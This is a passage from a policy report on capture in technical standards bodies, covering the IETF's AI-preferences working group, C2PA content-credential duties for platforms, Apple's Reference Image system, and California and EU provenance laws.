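Companies dominate attendance despite free entry, as Simcoe's figures showed. Jari Arkko, a former IETF chair, keeps counts of RFC authors that have long shown Cisco as their largest employer, with Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper also near the top. Equipment makers have also supplied many of the area directors. The IETF doesn't pay area directors, and the job can take up much of the working week, so a candidate usually needs an employer willing to release them. The limit of two places per employer applies to the committee that picks the directors, not to the directors.

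These companies have many authors, so the IETF hears about some problems much more often than others, though the companies compete and don't necessarily agree. Corinne Cath, who studied human rights advocates at the IETF, argued in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) that the organization is formally open, but its abrasive culture and unwritten rules drive people away, particularly women and people without engineering backgrounds. In a 2020 dissertation on the IETF, Niels ten Oever found that engineers resisted human rights proposals that conflicted with their aim of connecting networks. Both researchers had promoted human rights at the IETF, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in their conclusions.

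Travel adds to the cost. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the IETF's group on AI preferences or its smaller design team met in Brussels, London, Madrid, Zürich, Montreal and Toronto, among other places. People could take part remotely, but the human rights group's half-time engineer would still have had trouble keeping up with the meetings, the mailing list and the list of open issues.

### A standard for refusing AI

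Web publishers use a text file called robots.txt to list the pages they don't want crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, to visit. The file identifies crawlers by name, so a publisher that wants to refuse AI training has to keep track of every AI company's crawler. The IETF set up the AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to make this easier.

According to the charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group is to write a vocabulary for preferences, ways to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. The charter excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training. A finished standard would let publishers refuse AI use of their content, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had complied.

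Companies still have a reason to care about the wording. Most of the largest American and European AI developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to follow machine-readable preferences, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper, another former IETF chair, now directs a technology policy institute.

In April 2025 the IETF working group adopted a proposal from Open Future, a small digital policy non-profit, as its starting text, according to Open Future's *IETF working group will further develop our proposal for an opt-out vocabulary* (2025). Open Future did not need to pay a membership fee or be invited. It would be hard to imagine a small non-profit doing the same at C2PA, where a contributor has no vote on any draft.

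By June the group reported that it was nearly finished. It had until the end of August to send both specifications to the steering group. In September the chairs issued a last call, and several participants objected to the whole approach. About three weeks after the original deadline passed, the IETF moved it to August 2026.

The IETF chairs had misjudged the level of agreement. Open Future (2026) recalls that a design team in London seemed close to consensus, but its discussion of a broad category for AI use had been "somewhat rushed". The two positions on the category turned out to be "irreconcilable", and the editors kept it in the draft. The chairs later told participants that the strength of the disagreement had not been apparent at the time. Last call served its purpose, because people who had been silent or absent could still stop the text, but it also delayed the group by at least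 a year.

### Publishers, search engines and libraries

Publishers want search engines to send them readers, but many don't want AI systems to use their work to answer readers' questions. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026), some publishers argued at an April 2026 meeting that AI systems that look up web pages to answer questions were already replacing search traffic.

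Search companies object to preferences about AI as such, because they use AI throughout their ordinary search engines. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) accepts that AI is a technique, and that publishers should be able to object to a purpose instead. At a meeting in Zürich that October, the participants from AI developers that also run search engines backed preferences based on what the user sees, according to Open Future (2026), which doesn't name the companies. The editors drafted one category for AI output and another for search. The search category at first covered only links and word-for-word excerpts.

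Libraries, disability advocates and civil liberties groups worry that publishers will get too much control. Writing for EFF, Noble (2026) argued in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that the proposals could give websites a veto over archiving, investigative journalism and tools for disabled people. On this issue EFF, which fought the media companies over copy protection, is closer to the AI developers than to the publishers. RFC 8890 doesn't settle the matter, since a blogger who depends on visits and a blind reader who uses software to describe a page are both end users.

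These objections had some effect. In November 2025 a participant warned that a proposed catch-all category, "automated processing", would cover screen readers and captioning tools. Others wanted to keep it so that publishers could refuse uses nobody had thought of yet. The group didn't reach consensus, and the chairs expected the editors to remove the category. The source for this is the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), which is AI-generated and not the official record. However, minutes from IETF (2026) confirm that the group had removed many of the contentious terms by March.

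AI companies didn't get everything they might have wanted either. At the April meeting, participants compared a definition of training limited to generative models with a broader one covering AI models in general. Some feared that a company could train a model for another purpose under the narrow definition and later use it to generate text. In a poll of the room, participants strongly favoured the broader version. In another poll, 75% wanted to drop the word "verbatim" from the rule on search excerpts to allow for translation and text-to-speech. Both results were provisional until confirmed on the mailing list, and Keller and Thomson (2026) cautioned in that month's draft that none of its contents reflected consensus.

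People with less money complained about what the group chose to discuss. EDRLab, which works on digital publishing, asked why the group spent so much time on search when EDRLab considered the use of content in AI answers more important. *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, by digitalmedusa, uses the group as an example of how standards debates neglect the limited resources of small and open-source developers.

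### Four companies don't wait

The group also missed its second deadline. Cooper reported that by early November 2026 it was close to agreeing on a definition of training and had provisionally settled most of one for search. The argument over AI answers continued.

On 30 October Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted his own short draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Under it, a website would add an entry to robots.txt that names a purpose, AI training, instead of a crawler. Any company that supports the signal would apply the entry to its own training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day, and Kelley said that Anthropic had begun to implement it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year.

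Such a draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit one, and more than 1,000 arrive each year. The working group had already adopted a different draft with a similar mechanism, though Kelley's version would work sooner with many existing crawlers. Cooper points out that formal status may hardly matter if the four largest search and AI companies deploy the signal and websites change their files to match.

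The signal does help publishers. It replaces a growing list of crawler names with a single entry, and it uses the definition of training that the group had worked out in public. But it has no equivalent entry for search, although Google and Microsoft have nearly the whole web search market between them. At Google, a publisher can't use the signal to refuse training without also being left out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. At Microsoft, sites that rely on an older opt-out must switch by 1 March 2027 or lose it. The group had spent nearly two years discussing choices like these with publishers, libraries and bloggers.

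OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the signal a "voluntary effort" and a sign of the company's "continued participation" in the IETF's work. Cooper describes OpenAI's contributions to the group so far as minimal.

None of this proves capture. The companies may have wanted to give publishers something useful while the larger dispute dragged on, and the group can still adopt Kelley's draft, change it or reject it. Outsiders can follow the argument on the IETF mailing list, which shows two replies to Kelley within four days. But the people who control the software can put a text into use before the standards body has finished with it, as happened when browser makers left W3C to write HTML themselves. An IETF objection can stop a document, but it can't stop companies from launching products that use it.

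### What a consortium could copy

C2PA could copy the IETF's public mailing lists and drafts by changing its disclosure clause, with little downside beyond some awkwardness for its members. It could let contributors join every working group. It could also require chairs to publish a reason whenever they overrule a technical objection, which would give the human rights group's engineer something specific to dispute. Appeals could cover technical mistakes and go to people whom the steering committee didn't choose.

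C2PA could also easily adapt the random draw. It has several hundred contributors, more than enough to fill a ten-person committee that would nominate working-group chairs. A company and its affiliates could hold no more than two places between them. The steering committee would keep its final say over specifications but lose some control over who decides whether an objection has been answered.

Other features depend on the IETF's history. The IETF can do without membership dues because the Internet Society gets much of its money from the .org registry, though the IETF also relies on meeting fees and sponsors. Its participants have spent decades learning to accept a chair's judgement, but Resnick still found them slipping back into votes. Companies also have a reason to stay and negotiate because many IETF protocols need cooperation at both ends of a connection, whereas a social platform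 can drop a photograph's manifest without asking the camera maker.

Rough consensus would be the most dangerous IETF practice to copy on its own. If C2PA replaced its three-quarters vote with the chair's judgement but kept its current appeals process, a chair employed by one steering member could decide which objections counted, and a member who disagreed would have to appeal to that same person.

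## Checking what the standards require of their own members

C2PA requires a camera to tie every manifest to its photograph, but it doesn't require a social platform to keep the manifest or show it to anyone. Four of the 11 companies on its steering committee own large platforms. Capture might well explain this gap, but C2PA might also have left it out of caution, expecting platforms to ignore a stricter rule.

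To apply the three-part test to C2PA's specification, an outsider has to ask who must carry out each duty, what burden it places on them, whether they can refuse, and who checks that they comply.

### What C2PA makes mandatory

In technical standards, "must" and "shall" mark requirements, "should" marks a recommendation that a company can set aside for a good reason, and "may" marks an option. C2PA follows this convention but describes adoption as "opt-in", so even a "shall" binds only companies that choose to implement the specification.

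The table sorts the main duties in version 2.3 of the specification and in the accompanying non-binding guidance. C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 in January, and version 2.4 followed in April.

| Who bears the cost | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Camera makers, AI generators, editing software | Tie the manifest to its file with a hash | Mandatory |
| Camera makers, AI generators, editing software | Record whether the file is new or an existing one opened for editing | Mandatory |
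| AI generators | Identify new output as AI-generated | Mandatory |
| Camera makers, AI generators, editing software | Obtain a trusted timestamp | Recommended |
| Camera makers, AI generators, editing software | Let creators control which provenance data to include | Recommended |
| Editing software | Keep the manifests of imported files | Recommended |
| AI generators | Record the prompt and details of the model | Optional |
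| Checking tools | Recognise the issuers on C2PA's trust list | Mandatory |
| Checking tools | Show a warning with any data from an invalid manifest | Mandatory |
| Checking tools | Support more than one version of the specification | Optional |
| Platforms | Keep the manifest of an uploaded file | Recommended |
| Platforms | Show provenance information to users | Recommended |

The duty to identify AI output is the best evidence in C2PA's favour. It helps readers outside the consortia, and it applies to Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all have steering seats and write manifests for what their AI tools generate. C2PA also made its rules for these companies stricter seven months after Google joined the steering committee. Since version 2.1, published in September 2024, a manifest must record whether the file is new or already existed.

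However, a company can easily avoid this duty without breaking any rule by not writing a manifest. Meta, another steering member, marks its AI images in ordinary photo metadata instead, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. This metadata is unsigned, so anyone can change it without leaving a trace. When a company does claim to follow C2PA's rules, the conformance programme relies largely on the company's own account of its product.

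When a standard only recommends a practice, a company can skip it and leave others to deal with the consequences. For example, a manifest without a trusted timestamp stops being valid when its signing certificate expires. If an app maker uses a one-year certificate and doesn't add trusted timestamps, the credentials on its users' photographs will lapse within a year.

Platforms have the lightest duties. The specification covers software that writes or checks manifests, so a platform that does neither falls outside it. In its implementation guidance, C2PA describes removing a manifest completely as "not recommended", unless the file links to a copy stored elsewhere. Its advice on displaying credentials consists of "recommendations, not mandates".

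C2PA also removed the statement that lets creators refuse AI training from version 2.0 of its specification. Adobe and Microsoft, which both train models, were on the committee at the time. But C2PA removed the fields naming people in the same version, on the principle that a manifest should record what hardware and software did, and a creator's wishes don't fit that principle either. Creators can still attach a refusal under another group's rules.

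### What platforms do with the files

PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (June 2025) described two weeks of using a browser extension that displays credentials on web pages. PetaPixel found the extension "mostly useless" and blamed the standard's uneven adoption, not the software.

That October, the Washington Post uploaded one AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. The same month, the publication Indicator audited 516 posts on several platforms and found that about 30% had the correct AI label. One video can't establish a failure rate, and the Indicator audit measured labels, which a platform can add even if it discards the manifest.

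IPTC summarises another comparison, which looked at whether platforms recognised content from three AI companies. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for the best result:

| Platform | OpenAI content | Google content | Meta content | Steering seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Recognised | Recognised | Missed | Yes, through Microsoft |
| Pinterest | Recognised | Missed | Recognised | No |

Pinterest, which has no steering seat, did as well as LinkedIn, so a seat is a poor guide to how a company treats credentials. The standard itself causes some of the misses, because OpenAI and Google write manifests to different versions of the specification and C2PA requires a checking tool to support only one. A tool could therefore comply while reading OpenAI's manifests and ignoring Google's.

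Nobody appears to have published a comparable test across platforms in 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the results have improved. IPTC's July 2026 finding covers only LinkedIn, and TikTok's figure of 3 billion labelled items is the company's own. *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a guide by the marketing company Make Influence, says most large platforms follow the same pattern as LinkedIn, using the manifest to add their own label and then stripping the manifest from the file.

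A better test would record separately whether the downloaded copy still has its manifest, whether the platform links to a stored copy, and whether an ordinary viewer sees a label. LinkedIn would pass the last check but fail the first. Testing 20 files from each of five sources on six platforms would take 600 uploads, which a newsroom or university could manage.

### Is the platform gap capture?

The owners of YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok have enough votes on the steering committee to block a requirement to keep manifests. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks platforms have the necessary talent and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Quinn represents news publishers, who want readers to see their credentials, but LinkedIn can already read a manifest and display a pin, which supports his view.

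However, the gap probably existed before most of these companies joined the committee. C2PA's version history begins with the first release in December 2021, when Microsoft and Twitter were on the committee but Google, Meta and TikTok were not. None of the dozens of additions and removals it lists created or abolished a duty on platforms to keep manifests. The newer members therefore don't seem to have removed such a duty. At most they have prevented others from adding one, and there is no public record of anyone trying to add one.

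The work of signing is part of the explanation. A resized photograph no longer matches the hash in its manifest, so a platform that wants a valid credential on the smaller copy has to sign a new manifest. C2PA warns in its guidance that this is "not a lightweight operation" and advises companies to do it as rarely as possible. Suppose a platform receives 100 million images a day and makes five sizes of each. Signing every copy would take 500 million signatures a day, or nearly 5,800 a second. If only one image in 100 arrived with a manifest, the platform would need about 58 signatures a second, which is a small load for a company of that size.

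A platform could also avoid most of the signing by storing the original manifest and linking to it from the resized copy. The hash in that manifest wouldn't match the copy, but a reader could compare the copy with the manifest's thumbnail, if it has one. C2PA already allows manifests to be stored outside the file, and version 2.3 added a way to record that an image was resized without changing its proportions.

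Privacy is a better reason for caution. Platforms that strip metadata protect people who don't realise that their photographs contain location data. Some news publishers strip it too, and C2PA's guidance cites the New York Times as an example. A duty to keep every manifest would need an exception for anyone who removes a manifest to protect a source.

Cost and privacy are good reasons not to require a new signature on every copy or to force a manifest on someone who wants it gone. They are weaker reasons for letting a platform read a manifest, use it to make a label and then discard the manifest against the photographer's wishes. The platforms' own interests could plausibly explain why this is allowed, but it is also possible that nobody has proposed a rule against this because everyone expects it to fail.

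### Privacy: what outsiders won

Civil society groups have had more influence on privacy than on platforms' duties. The human rights organisation WITNESS took part in C2PA's assessment of possible harms and misuse. The specification now lists averting harm, including "threats to human rights", among its design goals. But as a general member, WITNESS has no vote on final approval.

The main protection in the core specification is that a manifest doesn't have to name anyone. C2PA also lets people redact a manifest. If a volunteer for the human rights group photographs a police beating and her phone writes the location into the manifest, the group can use its editing software to remove the statement that contains the location, then publish the new version.

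The software must record that it redacted something, and the record shows what type of information it was. It may not remove the list of actions or the hash. These rules stop a forger from secretly deleting the record of an edit, but they also let the police see that the group had something to hide. The original file still contains the location. If someone had already stored the first manifest online and linked it to the picture by a watermark, a search could recover the location.

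C2PA's guidance acknowledges the watermark problem and recommends that archives let creators redact or remove their manifests, and that software makers add such links only if the user agrees. The specification only "strongly" encourages companies to let creators control what goes into a manifest. A camera app could therefore record location with no way to switch it off and still follow the specification.

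Outsiders thus got a process, a set of principles and some useful features, but most of the duties that would require design work from companies stayed advisory. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) draws five lessons from the organization's time in C2PA. One is to make use of guidance that doesn't bind implementers, and another is to give human rights a place in a standards body's governance.

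### Where the names went

When C2PA removed named people from its specification in January 2024, the Creator Assertions Working Group took over the task of identifying them. The group's first specification, *Identity Assertion* (2024), approved that September, lets a photographer prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making a file.

The photographer's name therefore goes back into the same manifest, under rules from a body with its own governance documents. In its guidance, C2PA recommends this kind of identity assertion to anyone who wants credit for a file. Because the two bodies are separate, critics of the identity rules also have to take their case to a second group, which is a burden for a charity that can spare only half an engineer's time.

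The World Privacy Forum's 2025 review focused on this link between provenance and identity. Fortune's *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025) reported the reviewers' warning that the system generates large amounts of shareable data about creators and can connect to commercial, government and even biometric identity systems. The review did not examine the conformance programme, which had opened only that June, so it can't show whether certification has reduced the risk.

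WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026), which about thirty experts reviewed, describes seven scenarios in which someone uses provenance records to identify or profile people. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), the risk comes from the features that make credentials useful: the metadata trail, signed certificates and identity assertions. Journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers are among the most exposed.

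Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells one of the scenarios, in which a woman uses software that supports C2PA because her international distributors require it. The standard is voluntary for the software maker and the distributors, but she has to accept it or lose the work. The scenario shows why an optional safeguard may fail the person who needs it, since other people decide whether to switch it on. It is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

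Better privacy protection for signers is technically possible. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) describes how a signer can use a pseudonym or stay fully anonymous while still proving that a file is authentic. He also expects that platforms may one day favour files with a verified origin, which would make opting out harder.

The evidence for capture is weaker here than for platforms. Camera and software makers save money when safeguards are optional, but a single mandatory setting would also harm some investigators or sources, because they want different things from a record. That conflict doesn't explain why C2PA hasn't required software to offer a choice of settings, which it could do without deciding what anyone should choose.

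### Apple builds its own system

In September 2026 Apple, which had stayed out of C2PA, announced a system called Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro. The fullest outside account is by Sam Gregory of WITNESS, who worked on C2PA's harms modelling and received a briefing from Apple before the launch.

Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the camera sensor itself signs the picture. Each sensor creates its own key on the factory line and never releases the private half. When users choose the new mode, the camera restarts in a state where the sensor can't alter pixels. The sensor signs the raw data along with the earliest time it could have taken the picture. A security chip signs details such as the zoom and exposure, and soon afterwards the phone adds a latest possible time.

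The result is a "digital negative" that stays on the phone. If the user "develops" it, Apple's servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and phone belong together and turn the raw data into a viewable picture. Apple then signs that picture. The user can freely edit the ordinary photograph, and the Reference Image still shows what the sensor recorded.

Apple's method deals with several weaknesses in C2PA. All Reference Images have the same Apple signature, which doesn't identify a particular phone or its owner. Verification doesn't depend on location. If a sensor's pictures start to look physically wrong, Apple can revoke the images from that sensor alone, whereas Nikon had to withdraw every certificate issued for its service. Gregory calls the method the most reliable yet for showing that a photograph records reality.

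Apple nevertheless fills every role that C2PA divides among its members, certificate issuers and toolmakers. It makes the sensor, certifies the key, runs the server, signs the picture and decides what to revoke. Part of its fraud check is an AI model whose workings it keeps private. This secrecy makes cheating harder but prevents outsiders from checking the model for mistakes. Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the check can detect a photograph of a screen. A witness to a sudden event may not have time to switch to the special mode.

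Under the three-part test, Reference Image protects people outside Apple and costs the company money. But Apple can withdraw it at will, and no outsider checks that it works as promised, whereas C2PA at least lets WITNESS vote on a draft.

Apple's decision does show a weakness in the consortium, because one of the world's largest phone makers could build the system it wanted without persuading anyone. News agencies may now have to support two formats. Third-party tools for viewing Reference Images have been promised but aren't yet available. The feature wasn't available in China at launch, and iPhone 18 Pro users in the EU could view and develop the images but not take them, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026).

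Competition could still help photographers. If they start to prefer iPhones because of the sensor's signature, Google and Sony will have a commercial reason to match it, whatever minimum C2PA sets. Apple is evidently willing to use a competitor's technology for AI edits while keeping control of how its cameras prove that a photograph is real. MacRumors reports that Apple will add SynthID, Google's watermark for AI content, to most edited images later in 2026.

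None of this is good evidence that C2PA's members kept their own rules weak. Apple designs the sensor, the phone and the servers, so it can meet requirements that a consortium could hardly impose on every camera maker. A standard that required a signing sensor would exclude nearly every camera already on sale, including those from small manufacturers with no vote. Apple's system also has a different purpose, which is to prove what one sensor captured, whereas a C2PA manifest can record a file's history across several companies' tools.

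### The case for rules that companies will accept

People who build these products would defend C2PA's modest rules by arguing that a consortium can't fine anyone, so it should start with a standard that companies will ship and make it stricter once they depend on it. If it publishes a rule that platforms refuse to follow, readers see no more credentials than before, and the engineers have wasted their time, as W3C's did on XHTML 2. C2PA designed its system for easy adoption, reusing existing standards where it could, and never presented it as a cure for misinformation.

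A modest rule can help more viewers than a strict one if more platforms accept it. Suppose photographers upload 100 pictures with credentials. A strict rule requires platforms to preserve every manifest, and the platforms that accept it receive only ten of the pictures. A modest rule requires only a label, and the platforms that accept it receive 60 of the pictures but label half of them. The strict rule then helps viewers of ten pictures, and the modest rule helps viewers of 30. Labels are less useful than manifests because viewers have to trust the platform, but most viewers would never have inspected a manifest.

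C2PA's history partly bears this out. Its rules for software that writes and checks manifests have become stricter as more companies adopted them. Version 2.1 began requiring this software to record where an edit history begins and to check the records of the files used to make a picture. TikTok, which had no seat in the early years, now reads manifests and labels videos on a scale that a stricter standard might never have reached.

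The argument explains much less about platforms. More than four years after the first release, platforms had no firmer duty to keep manifests than at the start, although LinkedIn and TikTok had already built software to read them. The 2025 tests also suggest that modest rules had produced little visible protection. And the companies that would have to obey a strict rule can make it fail, as predicted, by refusing to follow it.

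C2PA could find out who is right without binding every platform by requiring any platform that advertises support for Content Credentials to keep each manifest, or link to a stored copy, unless the uploader asks it not to. LinkedIn and TikTok would have to change their systems or stop advertising support. If they stopped, the engineers who favour modest rules would have a good case. If the platforms' owners blocked the proposal in the steering committee, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than the present gap. However, under C2PA's disclosure rules, the public might never learn of the vote.

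## Deciding whether to join a consortium or rely on its standard in law

C2PA only recommends that platforms keep manifests, but from 1 January 2027 the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) forbids large platforms to "knowingly strip" certain provenance data, including some of the data in manifests, from the files they host. The statute protects data that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", without naming C2PA. The members of such a body therefore help decide what the law covers.

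Legislators have to decide how much of a legal rule to leave to a consortium. Civil society groups have to decide whether to spend their time participating in the consortium or lobbying legislators.

### What the laws require

| Law | Who must act | Wording that points to a standard | Applies from | Names C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | State of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards" | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | No |
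| EU code of practice | AI providers that sign it | Signed and time-stamped metadata, plus a watermark | Published 10 June 2026; voluntary | No |
| California SB 942 | AI providers with over 1 million monthly users | "widely accepted industry standards" | 2 August 2026 | No |
| California AB 853 | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | "widely adopted specifications" | 1 January 2027 | No |
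| California AB 853 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | "widely adopted specifications" | 1 January 2028, for new devices | No |

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires AI output to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. An amending regulation postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it kept Article 50's August date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the duty now covers both old and new systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

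The code of practice gives companies one way to comply. Six independent experts drafted it after consulting more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that sign can expect regulators to check them mainly against the code. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have since endorsed it as adequate.

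IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, though IPTC has an interest in this reading because it promotes signed credentials for news. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* emphasises that the code prescribes no single solution, because no technique meets all four legal requirements. Both can be right, because a company must combine several techniques but may have only one realistic supplier of rules for signed metadata.

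The code requires signatories to time-stamp the metadata wherever the time is available to the system, whereas C2PA only recommends a trusted timestamp. A public authority can therefore rely on a consortium's format and still turn one of the consortium's recommendations into a commitment.

Under the code, AI providers should also keep existing markings when someone feeds a marked file into their systems. But neither the code nor Article 50 closes the main gap in C2PA's own rules, which is that social platforms don't have to preserve a manifest.

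### California's duty on platforms

SB 942, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), requires large AI providers to offer a free detection tool and to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. AB 853 extends the law to platforms, which must detect provenance data that follows a qualifying specification, tell users whether a file came from an AI system or a camera, and let users inspect the details. Platforms can display the details, link to them, or let users download the file with the data attached. From 2028, new cameras must embed the maker's name, the device and the time by default.

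The rule against stripping data passes most of the three-part test that C2PA's rules for platforms fail. It protects photographers and readers outside the consortium, it burdens Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, and it is mandatory. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue to enforce it, but the statute doesn't set up routine testing, so they will need someone to bring them evidence.

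The penalty is also small if courts count violations only by the day. It is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a platform that strips data all year would owe about $1.8 million. Google's parent company takes in that much within minutes. The statute doesn't make clear whether each file also counts as a violation. If it does, the penalty for stripping data from 1,000 files would be $5 million.

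It doesn't define "established standards-setting body" either. C2PA probably qualifies, since it has published specifications since 2021 and has hundreds of members, but a platform facing a lawsuit could argue that a private coalition doesn't count. A platform could also argue that keeping a signature on a resized image isn't "technically feasible", although it could link to a stored manifest at modest cost.

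The wording also creates a privacy problem. AB 853 distinguishes data about a device or system from data traceable to a particular user, and it requires platforms to keep only the first kind. But it also requires them to keep digital signatures, which it defines as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the information. On a literal reading, a platform would have to keep a signature that names a photographer even if she asked for its removal. A photographer who knew the signature was there could still remove it before uploading.

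In the surveillance report that Techdirt quotes, WITNESS considers a hostile government a less likely near-term danger than a well-meaning regulator who doesn't understand what a mandate activates. It also points out that a government could require journalists to attach a registered identity without changing C2PA's specification. California could reduce the risk by letting uploaders opt out of preservation and by excluding signatures that identify individuals.

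### The route through ISO

A legislator who distrusts a consortium might prefer to cite ISO. ISO project 22144 would turn the specification for Content Credentials into an international standard. DIN's *Authenticity of information* lists the start date as 28 October 2024 and the responsible group as ISO's subcommittee on document file formats. National members were considering a full draft by January 2025, according to ISO's *Authenticity of Information*.

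The draft moved quickly because it took ISO's fast track, which skips the stages in which national experts would normally write and revise a text. At least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote must approve the text, according to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2026). Unlike at C2PA, abstentions therefore don't count against it.

This kind of scrutiny can be narrow. The Association for Information Science and Technology voted no on the draft standard, as recorded in its *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, but only because some of the draft's references to other standards were out of date. It thought the technical details were fine and raised nothing about privacy or platforms. Other reviewers may have gone further.

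In July 2026 DIN still listed only the draft from January 2025, and ISO does not appear to have published the standard by December. Since that draft, C2PA has released versions 2.3 and 2.4, and version 2.3 included changes that outside security researchers had suggested. A law that named the ISO edition could therefore require companies to follow an older and less secure text. If the law instead adopted C2PA's latest version automatically, nine steering members could change what it requires. A safer law would name a version and let a public regulator approve the next one after a consultation.

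ISO approval also wouldn't give national bodies control of C2PA's trust list or conformance programme, which would still decide whose pictures checking tools trust.

### Three official tests of procedure

Governments have long relied on private standards and have written criteria for judging the bodies that produce them. In 2000 a World Trade Organization (WTO) committee adopted six principles for international standards. These principles matter because WTO rules direct governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, and regulations that do so are presumed not to be unnecessary barriers to trade.

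Circular A-119, which the White House budget office last revised in 2016, directs American federal agencies to prefer standards from bodies with five procedural qualities but doesn't forbid them to use others. EU Regulation 1025/2012 lets the European Commission identify specifications from private consortia for use mainly in public procurement, if the specifications meet a list of criteria.

The table applies these tests to the 2025 text of C2PA's membership agreement and to C2PA's membership policy.

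| Test | What it asks for | What C2PA's rules provide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO: transparency | Drafts open to written comment from every member country | Drafts stay private unless C2PA releases them | Fails |
| WTO: openness | Membership without discrimination, at every stage | Any interested party may apply; steering seats are by invitation | Partly meets |
| WTO: impartiality and consensus | No privilege for particular suppliers | Impartial hearing promised; only steering members give final approval | Doubtful |
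| WTO: effectiveness and relevance | Standards that meet public and market needs without distorting competition | No procedure for checking this | Not covered |
| WTO: coherence | No overlap or conflict with other international standards | The working group advises on moving texts to W3C or ISO | Partly meets |
| WTO: development | Help for developing countries to take part | Specifications must suit devices common there; no help with taking part | Partly meets |
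| A-119: openness | A meaningful chance to take part, under transparent procedures | Free contributor level; some working groups closed to contributors | Partly meets |
| A-119: balance | Broad involvement, with no single interest dominating | "Balance" promised; no reserved seats or caps | Doubtful |
| A-119: due process | Notice, time to review, access to objections, fair resolution | Notice of meetings, and 30 days before final approval | Mostly meets, for members |
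| A-119: appeals | Impartial handling of procedural appeals | The chair hears appeals against the chair's own committee | Doubtful |
| A-119: consensus | General agreement after fair and open consideration | Similar definition, then a three-quarters vote | Mostly meets, for members |
| EU: openness | Decisions accessible to all interested parties in the market | No vote for contributors or non-members | Partly meets |
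| EU: consensus | No sustained opposition from any important interest; no favouritism | The chair judges whether opposition is sustained | Doubtful |
| EU: transparency | Archived decisions, public notice of new work, answers to comments | None of these required | Fails |
| EU: patent licences | Fair and reasonable terms, or free | Royalty-free, including for non-members | Meets |

The EU regulation also includes criteria for results, such as market acceptance, quality, maintenance and neutrality between suppliers. C2PA does well on public availability, since anyone can read its specifications for free. But the Joint Development Foundation's agreement doesn't guarantee this, because it lets a working group release a final specification only to participants.

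A WTO ruling makes the invitation rule a weakness. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body found that the body behind an agreement between governments was not open enough to count as an international standards body, because new countries could join only by invitation. C2PA accepts applications for its lower levels of membership, but a country challenging a law based on its specifications could point to the steering committee's invitation rule. Publication by ISO would largely remove that objection without changing who wrote the text.

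C2PA's 2025 agreement comes closer than version 5.0.1 did to having the qualities listed in Circular A-119. It added a clause on openness and a definition of consensus, and it requires whoever hears an appeal to be impartial. It also narrowed what members can appeal. A 2004 American law may explain these changes, because it limits antitrust damages against standards bodies whose procedures have the qualities in the circular.

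A body that follows fair procedures would pass all three tests even if it never adopted a rule its largest members dislike. The tests can still reveal missing safeguards. California's statute does not currently require an "established standards-setting body" to pass any such test. If the state required one to meet the circular's test, C2PA would have a reason to publish its drafts and seat more kinds of members.

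### What antitrust law forbids

Two US Supreme Court decisions show what a company may not do inside a standards body. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopted as law. The code allowed electricians to run wires through steel pipes. Indian Head, which made plastic pipes, proposed allowing those too, and the association's expert panel agreed.

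The proposal then needed approval at the annual meeting, where any member could vote. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes for wiring, and other steel companies recruited 230 people, including sales staff and one executive's wife, to join the association and vote no. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's written rules, but a jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

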